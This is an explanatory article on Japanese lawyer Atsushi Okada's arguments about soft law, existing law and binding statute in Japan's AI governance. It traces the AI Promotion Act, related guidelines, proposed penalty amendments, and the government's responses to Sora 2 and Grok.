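# Atsushi Okada on soft law and binding AI regulation in Japan

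## Who Atsushi Okada is and how Japan regulates AI

Atsushi Okada (岡田淳) is a Japanese lawyer and a partner at the Tokyo firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto. Since 2023 he has been a member of the main expert bodies that advise Japan's government on artificial intelligence. Japan governs AI mostly through non-binding guidelines and laws that predate the technology. A short 2025 statute, the AI Promotion Act, sets national AI policy and contains no penalties, but in November 2026 the government outlined amendments that would add them. Okada has written and spoken about when guidelines are enough, when existing law will do and when a country needs a new statute. He helped draft some of Japan's AI guidelines and belonged to the council whose report led to the Act.

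### Okada's practice and public posts

Okada works mainly on intellectual property, data and technology. According to *Atsushi Okada*, his profile page at the law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, he co-heads the firm's practice groups for those fields and for fintech, healthcare and AI, and regularly advises on new technology "across industries". He studied law at the University of Tokyo and at Harvard, spent a year with an American firm in Silicon Valley, and qualified in Japan in 2002 and New York in 2008. He has sat on data or privacy committees at several companies, including the recruitment group Recruit.

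His government work began in 2017, well before ChatGPT, when he joined a study group on contracts for AI and data at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and chaired one of its working groups. He joined METI's working group on AI governance guidelines in 2021, and in 2023 he joined the one that worked on the AI Guidelines for Business, the main non-binding guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI. METI's (経済産業省) *ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン ワーキンググループ 委員名簿* lists the 2023 group's eleven members, eight of them practising lawyers. Okada's part in later editions is less clear. METI's (経済産業省) *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 委員名簿* (March 2026), which lists the members of the study group on the same guidelines, does not include him.

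In 2023, Okada joined the AI Strategy Council, which the government launched that May. He is the only lawyer among the eight members listed in the Cabinet Office's (内閣府) *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*; the others were academics and company executives. After parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, a larger body, the AI Strategy Expert Panel, took over the advisory work. The Cabinet Office's (内閣府) *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) lists sixteen panel members, including all eight from the council. One of the new members is Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, so the panel's minutes have to distinguish between the two Okadas.

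Outside government, Okada joined a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's (LDP) AI project team in 2023. He also became an adviser to the AI Governance Association, and in January 2024 joined its council of experts on what the association calls behavioral objectives. The association has nearly 100 member companies and draws up policy recommendations, as its representative director, Hiroki Habuka, explained in *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank.

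Okada advises companies and also advises the state on the rules those companies will face. This overlap was ordinary in that working group, where most members were practising lawyers, and it gives him a close view of how businesses read guidelines. It also gives him a professional stake, and when he comments on the business guidelines he is commenting partly on his own work. Nothing here shows that a client shaped his views.

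### Hard law, soft law and sectoral law

Hard law means legally binding rules that courts or authorities can enforce. Under copyright law, for example, an author can sue someone who sells copies of their novel without permission, whatever machine made the copies.

Soft law guides conduct but is not legally binding. For example, an employer can model its rules for staff chatbot use on the AI Guidelines for Business, but no authority will fine an employer for ignoring the guidelines.

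Sectoral law is hard law for one field. For example, Japanese law allows only licensed doctors to practise medicine, and this rule applies to a company selling a diagnostic app even though the rule's drafters never thought of AI. On 24 November 2026, a government panel began to discuss how far AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed people, and who is responsible for contracts made by an AI agent, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's (日本時事新聞) *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か 政府の専門調査会が初会合、資格業務の線引きも論点* (2026).

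Hard and soft law overlap. Habuka told the CSIS audience that most Japanese guidance is reference material, but that following it may lower a company's risk in a civil suit. The link is tighter under the European Union's AI Act, because a company that meets certain technical standards is presumed to comply with the law. Guidance can also explain hard law. In April 2026 METI published a guide to civil liability for harm caused by AI, which applies existing law and treats AI that assists a person's judgment separately from AI that replaces it.

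Habuka explains Japan's heavy reliance on sectoral law by arguing that AI works by statistics and probability, so it often amplifies existing risks instead of creating new ones. If he is right, the regulators who already know medicine or road traffic are best placed to deal with AI in those fields. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model that could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, since no single sector's regulator is responsible for it.

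### Agile governance and its authors

Japanese officials use a method they call agile governance, in which the government works with business and other parties to repeatedly set, test and revise rules for fast-changing technology. Each cycle starts with a goal and a study of the risks. The government then issues a rule, usually as guidance, and companies work under it. Later, officials and companies check whether the rule has met its goal and still suits the current technology, then revise it and start again. In slides from 2025, the Cabinet Office describes this cycle with the management shorthand "plan, do, check, improve".

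The AI Guidelines for Business are the clearest example. METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the first version in April 2024. In the slides *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向*, METI official Nagano (永野, 2025) calls them a "living document" which the ministries update about once or twice a year, without a fixed timetable. Version 1.2, of 31 March 2026, added the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and of "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. Legislators could hardly have amended a statute that often. But this flexibility somewhat reduces legal predictability, which is how well a business or citizen can tell in advance what the law will require or allow.

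METI and, in good part, Habuka deserve credit for the idea, not Okada. Habuka worked at the ministry on secondment from 2018 and again in 2021–2022, and he told CSIS that he wrote several of its white papers on agile governance. METI also ran a study group on new governance models, and its (経済産業省) *Society5.0 における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第 17 回 議事録* (2022) does not name Okada among the participants.

Okada and Habuka are easy to mix up. Habuka has a profile at the same law firm, both sat on the working group for the business guidelines, and the firm lists a magazine series under both names, including Business Houmu's *AI Governance Consultation (3)* (2024). But the article with "agile governance" in its title, Mori Hamada & Matsumoto's *Designing Agile Governance as an Enabler of Innovative Society*, is among Habuka's publications. The titles the firm lists for Okada, such as Nikkei Robotics' *What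 will the future hold for AI Governance in Japan?* (2021), use only the term "AI governance". In his 2023 council paper, *法制度の観点を中心とした論点整理ペーパー*, Okada (岡田, 2023) favours timely and flexible updating of soft law, which is close in spirit to agile governance, but he doesn't use that term.

### The interim report of February 2025

For a while Japan seemed likely to legislate more strictly. An LDP concept paper in early 2024 and a Cabinet Office white paper that May both recommended regulatory measures for large foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other products are built on. Habuka attributes this to the influence of the EU and the United States, which were also moving toward regulation at the time.

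The government set up an AI Policy Study Group in August 2024 to work out the legal framework. According to Fukuoka's *AI新法を読み解く* (福岡, 2025), the draft of the group's interim report came out on 26 December and was open to public comment until 23 January. The study group and Okada's AI Strategy Council jointly issued the final version on 4 February 2025.

Its central rule is that the state should rely on existing law, sectoral regulation and soft law as far as possible, and make new rules only where voluntary measures by business are not enough, according to MoFo Tech's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation in 2025*, a law firm's summary. This allows binding law when the evidence shows that voluntary measures fall short. The council and the study group also wanted a legal basis for government guidelines and for surveys of what companies do, because a state can't tell whether voluntary measures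 work unless it can collect information.

Habuka gave three reasons for the retreat from the 2024 proposals. Experts still found it hard to assess the safety of advanced models. Abroad, President Trump had repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI, and Europeans had begun to worry about overregulation. At home, the October 2024 election had left the ruling party without a majority, which made large reforms difficult to pass. Only the first reason concerns AI itself, since the other two are political circumstances that can change.

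### The AI Promotion Act

The cabinet sent the bill to parliament on 28 February 2025. Parliament passed it on 28 May, most of it took effect on 4 June, and it has been fully in force since 1 September. The law has 28 articles, most of them addressed to the state. Article 18 requires a national Basic Plan for AI, and Articles 19 to 28 create an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister belongs to.

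Article 7 is the provision that matters for companies. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), it contains two duties of different strength. Businesses are to "strive" to use AI actively, an unusual legal duty, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The article applies even to firms that only use generative AI in their office work. The responsible minister told parliament that it also covers foreign companies doing business with people in Japan.

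Some English accounts make the second duty sound weaker. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), describes a non-binding duty to "endeavor to cooperate". The Cabinet Office's summary uses "must cooperate", so One Asia Lawyers' reading is better. There is no penalty for breaching either duty.

Article 16 is the nearest thing to an enforcement power in the law. It says the state "shall", rather than "may", gather information, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice based on what it finds. There are no penalties, and Okada has spoken about what effect these measures have without them.

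A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working and to take any measures it finds necessary. The lower house committee added a resolution that repeats the interim report's test: if new risks appear that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle, the government should consider regulatory measures in proportion to the risk.

### The guidelines under and beside the Act

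Article 13 requires the state to prepare a guideline in line with international norms. The Expert Panel discussed it from its first meeting in September 2025, with Okada present, and the AI Strategy Headquarters adopted it on 19 December. The guideline is not binding. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) points out that it neither defines "appropriate" development and use of AI nor sets mandatory standards. Each organisation is to judge for itself what is appropriate, based on what its AI does and its own role in society.

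The guideline is more concrete about what companies should work on. They should involve senior management in overseeing AI throughout its life cycle and explain, within reason, where training data came from. They should also look for ways criminals could misuse their systems, develop watermarks or other ways to recognise AI output, and plan for breakdowns. Firms whose AI has great social influence should also consider how to share profits with the owners of the data behind it.

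The AI Guidelines for Business are older than the Act and more practical, with checklists and separate advice for developers, providers and users. One Asia Lawyers describes a layered system in which the Act sets principles, the Article 13 guideline gives general direction, and the business guidelines cover daily work. Copyright, privacy and sectoral laws also apply, with any existing sanctions.

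### Changes since August 2026

In July 2026 the cabinet adopted a second Basic Plan, which committed the government to review its AI rules, including the Act, actively and continually. On 11 November, as part of this review, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft that would require companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance to take safety measures. The state could demand reports, make recommendations and finally issue orders backed by penalties, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's (日本時事新聞) *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

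A fuller outline followed a week later. It targets providers, including foreign companies, of high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's (日本時事新聞) *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), penalties would apply only to a company that fails to report or defies an order. An inadequate safety measure would not by itself bring a fine.

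The government's reason is that it needs some means of dealing with companies that refuse to talk to it at all, according to IT Home's (IT之家) *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), which relays the Japanese news agency Kyodo. A duty to cooperate does little against such a company, so the case for new law fits the test of February 2025. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) reported that a government AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November with the new state powers and the penalties. The Act of 2025 remains unchanged until parliament passes an amendment.

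## What Okada argued in his 2023 paper

On 26 May 2023, about two weeks after the AI Strategy Council first met, Okada gave the council a signed three-page paper. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) published it alongside papers by five other members. Okada wrote in note form and left many of his points as open questions for the council, so not every line is a recommendation. All quotations from the paper and the related minutes and reports are translated from Japanese.

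The AI Strategy Council's (AI戦略会議) *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the minutes of that day's meeting, does not name the speakers. But one series of remarks follows Okada's paper almost point by point, and the speaker mentions making the same point about hard and soft law at the previous meeting. These remarks are probably Okada's, as are the matching ones in the minutes of 11 May. They explain several things he only hints at in the paper.

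### Old problems and new ones

Okada begins by writing that much of what people say about generative AI continues older debates. He argues that policymakers should identify which problems are specific to AI, or to generative AI, and then check whether existing laws, guidelines and institutions can handle them. If they can't, the government should consider a response. He calls excessive regulation and government surveillance undesirable, but says Japan should regulate where it is truly necessary.

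The council's joint paper of the same day, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), follows the same order, for example in its treatment of crime. A fraudster might use a cloned voice to phone an elderly woman, pose as her son and ask for money. AI makes this old trick easier to carry out and more convincing, but the Penal Code already punishes fraud. The members also thought that people could get instructions for making weapons or drugs more easily from a chatbot than from a search engine, and that such information would be harder to delete. They would still rely on existing criminal law first, and look at foreign solutions if that fell short.

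This order puts the burden on whoever wants a new rule, because they must first show a gap. Okada does not say how big the gap must be or who decides. When the members discussed privacy, they noticed that it may be hard to check whether AI developers handle data as they should, and so whether there is a gap.

### Both sides of the balance

Okada calls the either-or debate about hard and soft law "unproductive". He wants policymakers to weigh the merits and drawbacks of each and find a suitable balance.

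Okada argues that well-designed hard law protects individual rights and can also make regulation more predictable for business. For example, a company that wants to sell software for screening job applicants can work out the cost and launch if a statute sets out the checks it must make. If the company knows only that regulators are uneasy, its lawyers may advise it to wait. Okada concludes that policymakers should not rule hard law out. Matching remarks in the AI Strategy Council's (AI戦略会議) *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the minutes of 11 May, are more specific about where hard law could help: serious violations of human rights, threats to national security and interference in democracy. The remarks also describe reasonable rules on such risks as often "win-win" for companies, individuals and content owners.

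However, Okada writes that regulation easily goes out of date in a fast-moving field and can hold back innovation. He therefore also wants soft law, which the government can update as the technology and its uses change. According to the remarks of 11 May, Japanese statutes tend to define their scope in such detail that they can't keep up, so some things that need regulating are left out, while rules that have lost their purpose stay in force. The speaker expected more laws based on principles, which would leave companies to judge their own risks, and rejected the idea that passing a law solves everything.

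Some of his colleagues leaned further toward soft law. One member wanted to rely on it "as far as possible", and another argued on 26 May that nobody should start by assuming strong legal regulation. The joint paper includes the warning against an either-or choice and a call for both predictability and flexibility. The members settled its wording in private after the ministers' session, so the documents do not show how much of it is Okada's.

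The paper states this balance so generally that it is hard to disagree with, since nobody favours badly designed regulation. Its list of things to settle before making any new rule is more useful.

### Seven questions for a new rule

In slightly simplified form, Okada's questions are:

1. Does the problem belong under existing law, or does it need a special AI law?
2. If the rules depend on risk, which AI counts as "high-risk"?
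3. What should developers, providers and users each have to do?
4. How should lawmakers combine detailed rules ("do not exceed 50 km/h") with principles ("drive safely")?
5. What would encourage companies to govern themselves, beyond simple orders about their conduct?
6. Does the rule fit international rule-making, including technical standards?
7. How can the state enforce the rule effectively, including against foreign companies?

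Okada doesn't rank these questions by importance, and two officials could work through them and reach opposite conclusions. He also doesn't define "high-risk", although nearly everything in a risk-based law depends on that definition. At the meeting he asked for concrete categories without proposing any. His question about foreign companies is still relevant. A rule that Japan could enforce only at home would put its own firms at a disadvantage, and the amendments the government outlined in November 2026 would cover foreign providers.

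Okada thought it was difficult to make sure that self-governance works. In the minutes of 26 May, the speaker mentioned Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms as a possible model. The law is a form of co-regulation, in which a statute sets duties, and industry codes or guidelines fill in the detail. It requires a limited group of businesses to disclose the main factors behind their rankings. The speaker thought the law held lessons for AI policy, but wondered how much anyone could learn about an AI system from a list of main factors.

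### Labels on AI-made content

Okada uses compulsory "made with AI" labels to show why the debate needs technical knowledge and an understanding of how businesses behave. He does not apply his seven questions to this example, but a law requiring a label on every AI-made image would be a good test case for them.

Existing law already covers some of the harm. Someone who spreads a fake picture to ruin a shop's reputation may be committing a crime, whatever tool they used. A general duty to disclose how a picture was made would go further, although some companies already address this in their terms of use. A rule for all images would also ignore large differences in risk. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon affected share prices, whereas an AI-drawn tree in the background of a video game harms nobody.

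The duty could fall on the developer, who can build a watermark into the model, on the company that offers the service, or on the user who posts the image. None of these options is completely reliable. A Cabinet Office panel on intellectual property discussed the technology that October, according to the minutes *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第１回）* (2023). Okazaki, a member with technical expertise, explained that people can always build a model that adds no watermark, and that slight rewording makes AI-written text hard to detect. A games industry specialist said that detection tools no longer recognise AI-made backgrounds once studios put them into a game engine. Okada had raised a similar worry in May, that AI-made and other material would mix until nobody could separate or trace them.

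Mixed works also make the law hard to word. A rule to "label every AI-made image" could absurdly require a film to carry a label for one artificial cloud. A principle such as "do not mislead viewers about where an image comes from" avoids that problem, but leaves the film studio less sure what to do. The state could encourage studios to keep their own records of the tools they use. Because games and films sell worldwide, a label specific to Japan would be a nuisance for companies that already worry about matching European and American rules.

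Okada's strongest doubts concern enforcement. If the authorities can't recognise an unlabelled AI image, only honest companies will label their work. He feared that a duty would simply drive the practice "underground". This is a strong argument against making everyone label everything, but a much weaker one against a narrow duty for, say, the largest image services, which the authorities can find and inspect. The games specialist thought universal watermarks unrealistic but still considered watermarks effective for identifying original photographs.

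Okada asked how a labelling duty could work and did not reject the idea. He returned to the subject in a later magazine article on digital watermarks, which is listed in his profile at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto.

### Old rules and uniform consent

A country can also have too many rules for AI, or the wrong ones. Okada wants procedures for relaxing existing regulation to be faster and easier to use, so that old rules don't deter companies from trying new business.

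Okada's main example of badly fitting law is privacy law. In Japan a company generally needs a person's consent before it passes their personal data to a third party, and Okada objects that the law applies this principle uniformly. If a clinic wanted an AI company to summarise its patient notes, for example, its lawyers might argue that loose notes are not "personal data" because they are not in a searchable database, that using a cloud service is not "provision" to a third party, or that the clinic is only entrusting work to a contractor. If those arguments failed, they could interpret "consent" broadly. Okada suspects that lawyers are reaching the limits of this kind of interpretation.

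He also notes that public web pages may contain sensitive personal information. Companies face restrictions on acquiring such information, so a developer that collects pages in bulk can run into those restrictions without looking for it. His other example is that a chatbot may make false statements about a real person. At the meeting, he left open whether privacy law or measures against false information should address this problem.

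Okada worries that Japan's privacy law fails to regulate some things it should while keeping restrictions it could relax. To fill the gaps, he suggests considering principles such as keeping data accurate and collecting no more than necessary, along with privacy impact assessments, in which a company studies a system's risks to people's privacy. He also warns that amending the law would have effects well beyond AI.

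This is in some tension with his case for hard law. He values statutes because they can make the law predictable, but a principle such as "collect no more than necessary" gives a company less guidance than a fixed rule does. Okada asks how to combine rules and principles but does not answer. His privacy examples do support the claim that detailed rules go out of date, since lawyers have to stretch definitions that do not fit.

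### Copyright and guidelines of unclear status

Okada is more content with copyright law. He thinks its basic approach, after recent amendments, generally balances innovation and protecting rights well. Japanese law lets people use copyrighted works for information analysis without the creators' permission under certain conditions, according to National Law Review's *Japanese Government Identified Issues Related to AI and Copyrights* (2023).

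But he asks whether the law has achieved its purpose. People call Japan a "machine learning paradise", yet its AI industry lags behind. The law may have helped foreign AI companies while harming Japan's own content industry. He also raises the idea of a scheme to pay content owners whether or not anyone has infringed their rights. He is cautious about it because existing compensation schemes have had problems and the matter may not belong in copyright law. The speaker in the minutes adds that this is not a call to introduce such a scheme immediately.

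In the same part of the paper, Okada says that guidelines might clarify how the law applies to abusive uses of AI. But the courts have the final say on interpretation, and he sees problems in relying too much on "guidelines of ambiguous status". This reservation is notable because people often place him on the soft-law side.

He had several chances to develop it that autumn. On 5 September he gave his views to a copyright subcommittee of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, according to his firm's announcement, *Atsushi Okada states his opinions regarding policy on copyright and AI* (MHM, 2023). A month later he told the Cabinet Office's intellectual property panel that his presentation to the subcommittee had covered AI governance. The panel's minutes name the speakers, and Yosuke Okada was absent that day, so the remark is certainly Atsushi Okada's.

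Atsushi Okada told the panel that refining the interpretation of copyright law was very important, but could end up as "a picture of a rice cake", the Japanese equivalent of pie in the sky, unless AI companies were reasonably transparent and accountable. An illustrator may have a strong legal argument that a company misused her drawings, but it won't help her much if she can't find out whether the company trained its model on them, and Okazaki pointed out that only the model's maker can check. Okada also suggested exploring whether good governance, including technical safeguards, could give a company some protection from liability, or whether a lack of safeguards should count against it. Either change would give voluntary measures a legal effect, and Okada expressly included new legislation among the options.

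### Does soft law give less certainty than statute?

Guidelines do not bind courts, so a company that follows one can still lose a lawsuit. The intellectual property panel, of which Okada was a member, stated on the cover of its interim report, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会 中間とりまとめ* (2024), that the contents had no legally binding force and were not a definitive legal assessment. Frequent updates to guidelines add to the uncertainty.

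A binding statute does not remove uncertainty by itself, though. In *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題*, the legal scholar Yoshiyuki Tamura (田村, 2025) asks when the output of generative AI counts as a protected work. The Copyright Act treats only a person who performs a creative act as an author, but no Japanese court was yet known to have ruled on AI output. Tamura discusses a related case from 1984, in which the Kochi District Court remarked in passing that a breeder who produces a beautiful long-tailed rooster through crossbreeding and special care has not created a copyrighted work.

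A guideline is less final than a statute, but it can be more detailed and can be issued sooner. Hard law gives the most certainty when its duties are specific or when courts have already interpreted them. Specific duties, however, become outdated fastest as technology changes. Okada's claims that statutes can make the law predictable and that they go out of date are both plausible, but the tension between them is greatest in the statutes that companies would find clearest.

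### Does regulation slow innovation?

Okada asserts that regulation can hold back innovation, but his three-page paper gives no evidence for this, such as a study, figures or an example of a product that a rule delayed. That is understandable in a short discussion paper, and he does hedge. He presents the effect as one aspect of regulation in fast-changing fields, and the matching remarks of 11 May include the point that suitable hard law does not necessarily impede innovation. The question was already under discussion in February 2023, when the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe (三部, 2023) asked in *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応* whether regulation was necessary or just in the way.

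The copyright example in Okada's paper suggests instead that permissive law is not enough to produce innovation, though it does not prove that strict rules are harmless. If permissive law were enough, a "machine learning paradise" should have a strong AI industry. Other council members wanted more computing power, better data and more skilled people, all of which a country can lack whatever its regulations.

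Okada gave the intellectual property panel a better argument in October. Some companies, he said, had already collected huge amounts of data freely and built good models with it. If the law now let every website refuse data-collecting crawlers, those companies would keep their advantage, while newcomers could no longer gather the data they needed. Strict demands could therefore protect the firms that were first. Okada offered no data for this either, but he described a mechanism that researchers could check, for instance by comparing the number of new entrants before and after such a rule. The argument also depends on the rule's design, and it has little force against a duty that applies only to the largest developers.

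## What he said about a law without penalties, and how it has worked

On 2 June 2025, five days after parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, the AI Strategy Council met. The first member to speak acknowledged that the Act's enforcement was weak and that people disagreed about this, but asked the government to treat the lack of penalties as a strength. The speaker was very probably Okada, but the minutes, the Cabinet Office's (内閣府) *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), identify only the chair and the politicians and call everyone else "member".

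### Who was speaking

Only five council members attended, and Okada was the only lawyer among them. The order of the remarks is also consistent with him having made the ones on law. After the chair, Yutaka Matsuo, the attendance list names Okada; Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor; Yohei Sadoshima, who runs an agency for manga artists; and Shinichi Yamaguchi, who studies misinformation. The remarks cover law, AI research, manga and anime, and deepfakes, in that order. A final set, on labour shortages and robots, would suit Matsuo.

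Okada's later statements also suggest that he was the June speaker. The June speaker complained about how long it takes to amend privacy law and mentioned the government's work on digital administrative reform, and Okada raised both subjects under his own name in September. In April 2026 he asked the government to make quick use of the Act's investigative powers, much as the June speaker had. But he had not called the lack of penalties a strength in any of his named remarks to the Expert Panel up to then, so identifying him as the June speaker remains an inference.

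### The argument against penalties

Okada said that new technology raises many problems that are not clear-cut, and that in such cases authorities have sometimes become more cautious about enforcement when the law carries penalties. Under a flexible law without penalties, he said, officials and companies don't need to be so timid, and officials can raise a problem early and find out what is going on.

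An app that imitates a living actor's voice might infringe the actor's publicity rights, break unfair competition law, or be legal. To fine the company behind it, an official would need to be confident that it had broken a rule and that a court would agree, while the company's lawyers would tell it to say as little as possible. If the official could only ask questions and give advice, they could call the company the next day.

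Okada thought this would help most with problems that cross several fields of law, practices whose legality is unclear, and disputes that Japan has mostly left to private lawsuits. He wanted a law without penalties, but he also wanted the AI Strategy Headquarters, the cabinet-level body that the Act created, to take on these issues actively.

Speed was part of soft law's appeal. Okada said that amending the privacy law takes enormous energy, and that the discussion behind an amendment may be out of date by the time it takes effect several years later. Meanwhile, Japan could learn from foreign enforcement and lawsuits against companies such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, whether as models or as warnings.

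Matsuo included the argument in his summary of the meeting. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba then said that if AI infringed people's rights, the state would need to investigate under the Act and guide or advise companies where necessary.

Okada gave no example of an authority that had hesitated. His argument also works better against some penalties than others. Before fining a company for copying a voice, an official would have to settle the unclear question of whether the copying is allowed. A fine for ignoring a letter would only require showing that the company didn't reply, and the whole approach depends on companies replying.

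### What suits legislation and what doesn't

The Expert Panel's minutes name the speakers, so Okada's remarks can be identified from September 2025 onward. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the first meeting, on 19 September, he said that law tends to lag behind new technology, especially with AI, but that this is not necessarily bad. He added that some areas suit legislation and others do not, and that it is important to separate them properly.

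The minutes are only a summary, and they don't include a list of areas or a reason why the lag may be harmless. One possible reason is that lawmakers who wait can see which harms actually occur, though people can be harmed in the meantime.

Okada was more specific about sectoral law. He wanted the government to review the rules for medicine, finance and autonomous driving to further promote the use of AI. He seems to have meant mainly removing obstacles. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, another lawyer on the panel, gave an example of an obstacle at a later meeting, saying that road traffic law makes it practically impossible for a humanoid robot to walk on a public road.

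Okada said that copyright disputes over AI were increasing and that statutes and ministry guidance naturally could not resolve every case, so he left the final decision to the courts. He said Japan had tried to balance the roles of parliament, ministries and courts, and to combine law with technology and contracts. For instance, a newspaper might license its archive to an AI developer, which might add a filter to stop its chatbot from reproducing whole articles. If the two still disagreed, a judge would decide. The head of the government's intellectual property secretariat described the same mix of "law, technology and contracts" at the meeting, so Okada was defending an established policy.

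Yosuke Okada, a different person from Atsushi Okada, told the same meeting that companies should build their own governance because laws and guidelines may come too late.

Courts can only help people who are able to bring a case. Atsushi Okada made a related point in 2023, warning that refining copyright law would achieve little unless AI companies were reasonably transparent. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of a meeting on 5 December 2025, he wanted to keep the existing Copyright Act and take the discussion of transparency further. He also asked that the national Basic Plan for AI address transparency and payments to rights holders together, without leaning too far toward payments.

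### Complaints about the guideline

Okada was quite critical of the soft law the government was drafting under the Act. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, when the panel discussed an outline of the Article 13 guideline on 4 November 2025, he told officials to pay more attention to whether it matched existing documents such as the AI Guidelines for Business. He gave three examples: the outline listed returns to owners of intellectual property as the only element of innovation, it lumped fairness and safety together, and its definitions of transparency and accountability were vague. He said the government should explain any intentional differences and remove the rest.

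He also objected that the outline was written too much with developers in mind. A hospital that uses a diagnostic system has different concerns from the company that trained it, though safety and transparency matter to both. Okada wanted the guideline to state more clearly which points applied to whom.

These complaints are about drafting, but they matter for legal predictability. A company that reads two government documents with slightly different definitions of transparency can't tell whether it has one duty or two. Because neither document is binding, a court is unlikely to settle the question soon.

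At the same meeting he was wary of numerical targets in the Basic Plan. He said officials might focus resources on whatever had a numerical target, and that the number could soon be out of date. He accepted targets if the government checked and revised them, and he wanted deadlines and responsible bodies named whether or not there were targets.

### Deepfakes and the Act's powers

In December, Okada asked the government to work out how far existing law covers deepfakes and whether anything more is needed, and then to tell the public. He said work on sexual deepfakes of minors already had a timetable, but the government also needed a policy for other kinds. As in his 2023 paper, he wanted to look for gaps in existing law before proposing new rules. Within weeks, the Grok affair made the question urgent.

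The clearest statement on enforcement attributed to him by name came on 9 April 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he called on the government to use the Act's investigative powers nimbly against malicious infringements of rights, to make enforcement more effective. He also said it should help rights holders who are willing to license their work get paid. He feared that a simple fight between copyright owners and AI companies could hollow out both the content and AI industries, since creators now need generative AI too.

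Okada wanted to pursue both aims "within the framework of the current AI Act". He also said the government should constantly re-examine the Act, so he was not ruling out an amendment. His priority in April was to use the state's existing powers as fully as possible.

By then the government had faced two prominent cases in which to try them.

### Sora 2

On 30 September 2025, four weeks after the Act came fully into force, OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes videos with sound from written instructions. Users soon made videos that closely resembled *Dragon Ball*, *Spirited Away* and other anime.

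The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on Monday 6 October to prevent copyright infringement, and the responsible minister, Minoru Kiuchi, announced the request that Friday, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said on television that Sunday that the government wanted OpenAI to seek rights holders' permission in advance ("opt-in") instead of leaving them to object ("opt-out"), and to let them request deletions (The Japan Times, 2025). He also said that rights holders should be paid when their characters appear.

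This seems to have been an ordinary request, not an investigation under Article 16, which covers gathering information and giving guidance. The lawmaker Akihisa Shiozaki treated Article 16 as a further step, writing in a post quoted by Comics Beat that if the situation did not improve, the government should consider using it to ask about Sora 2's specifications, filters and record of deletions. The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2* described this as a threat of legal action, which is too strong, because Article 16 leads to guidance and advice, not a lawsuit or a fine.

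OpenAI responded to the criticism. Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2* (2025) lists the company's plans as of 10 October: an opt-out system for rights holders, more transparency about training data and stronger filters. By that account, OpenAI was not offering the opt-in system that Japan had asked for.

It is doubtful that the Act produced even this. OpenAI had faced a backlash over copyright since shortly after the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders finer control in a blog post on 4 October, according to *Japanese Government Makes Formal Request For OpenAI To Stop Copyright Infringement* on the news aggregator Ground News. If that date is right, the promise came two days before Japan's request. The possibility of an investigation may have encouraged OpenAI to keep its promise, but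 there is no direct evidence of that.

### Grok

In early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children, and the images spread on his social network X. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general began investigating two days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

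The company had already limited image generation the week before. On 14 January it announced that it had blocked all X users from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for AI strategy, said publicly that the government had asked X for immediate improvements and had received no response, according to The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X’s AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026). The government threatened "all possible measures", its sternest warning until then, according to Kwaak's *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (2026). It is unclear whether the government was acting under Article 16 or simply making a request.

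Japan had made its request before that statement, so the request may have added to the pressure on X. But X announced its main restriction while Britain and California were both investigating, and it had not answered Japan. Foreign investigations and public outrage explain the change better than the Japanese Act does.

The British case is also some evidence against the claim that penalties make authorities timid. Ofcom can impose very large fines under the Online Safety Act, yet it opened its investigation before Japan issued its public warning and continued it after X announced the restrictions. This evidence is limited because the June speaker was talking about unclear cases, and sexual images of children are a fairly clear one. Opening an investigation is also a much smaller step than imposing a fine.

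### Companies that did not cooperate

The government carried out investigations under Article 16, but officials recorded in the 18 November 2026 outline for amending the Act that some businesses had not cooperated, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. They named neither the companies nor the investigations. X's silence in January looks similar, but nothing in the outline links the two.

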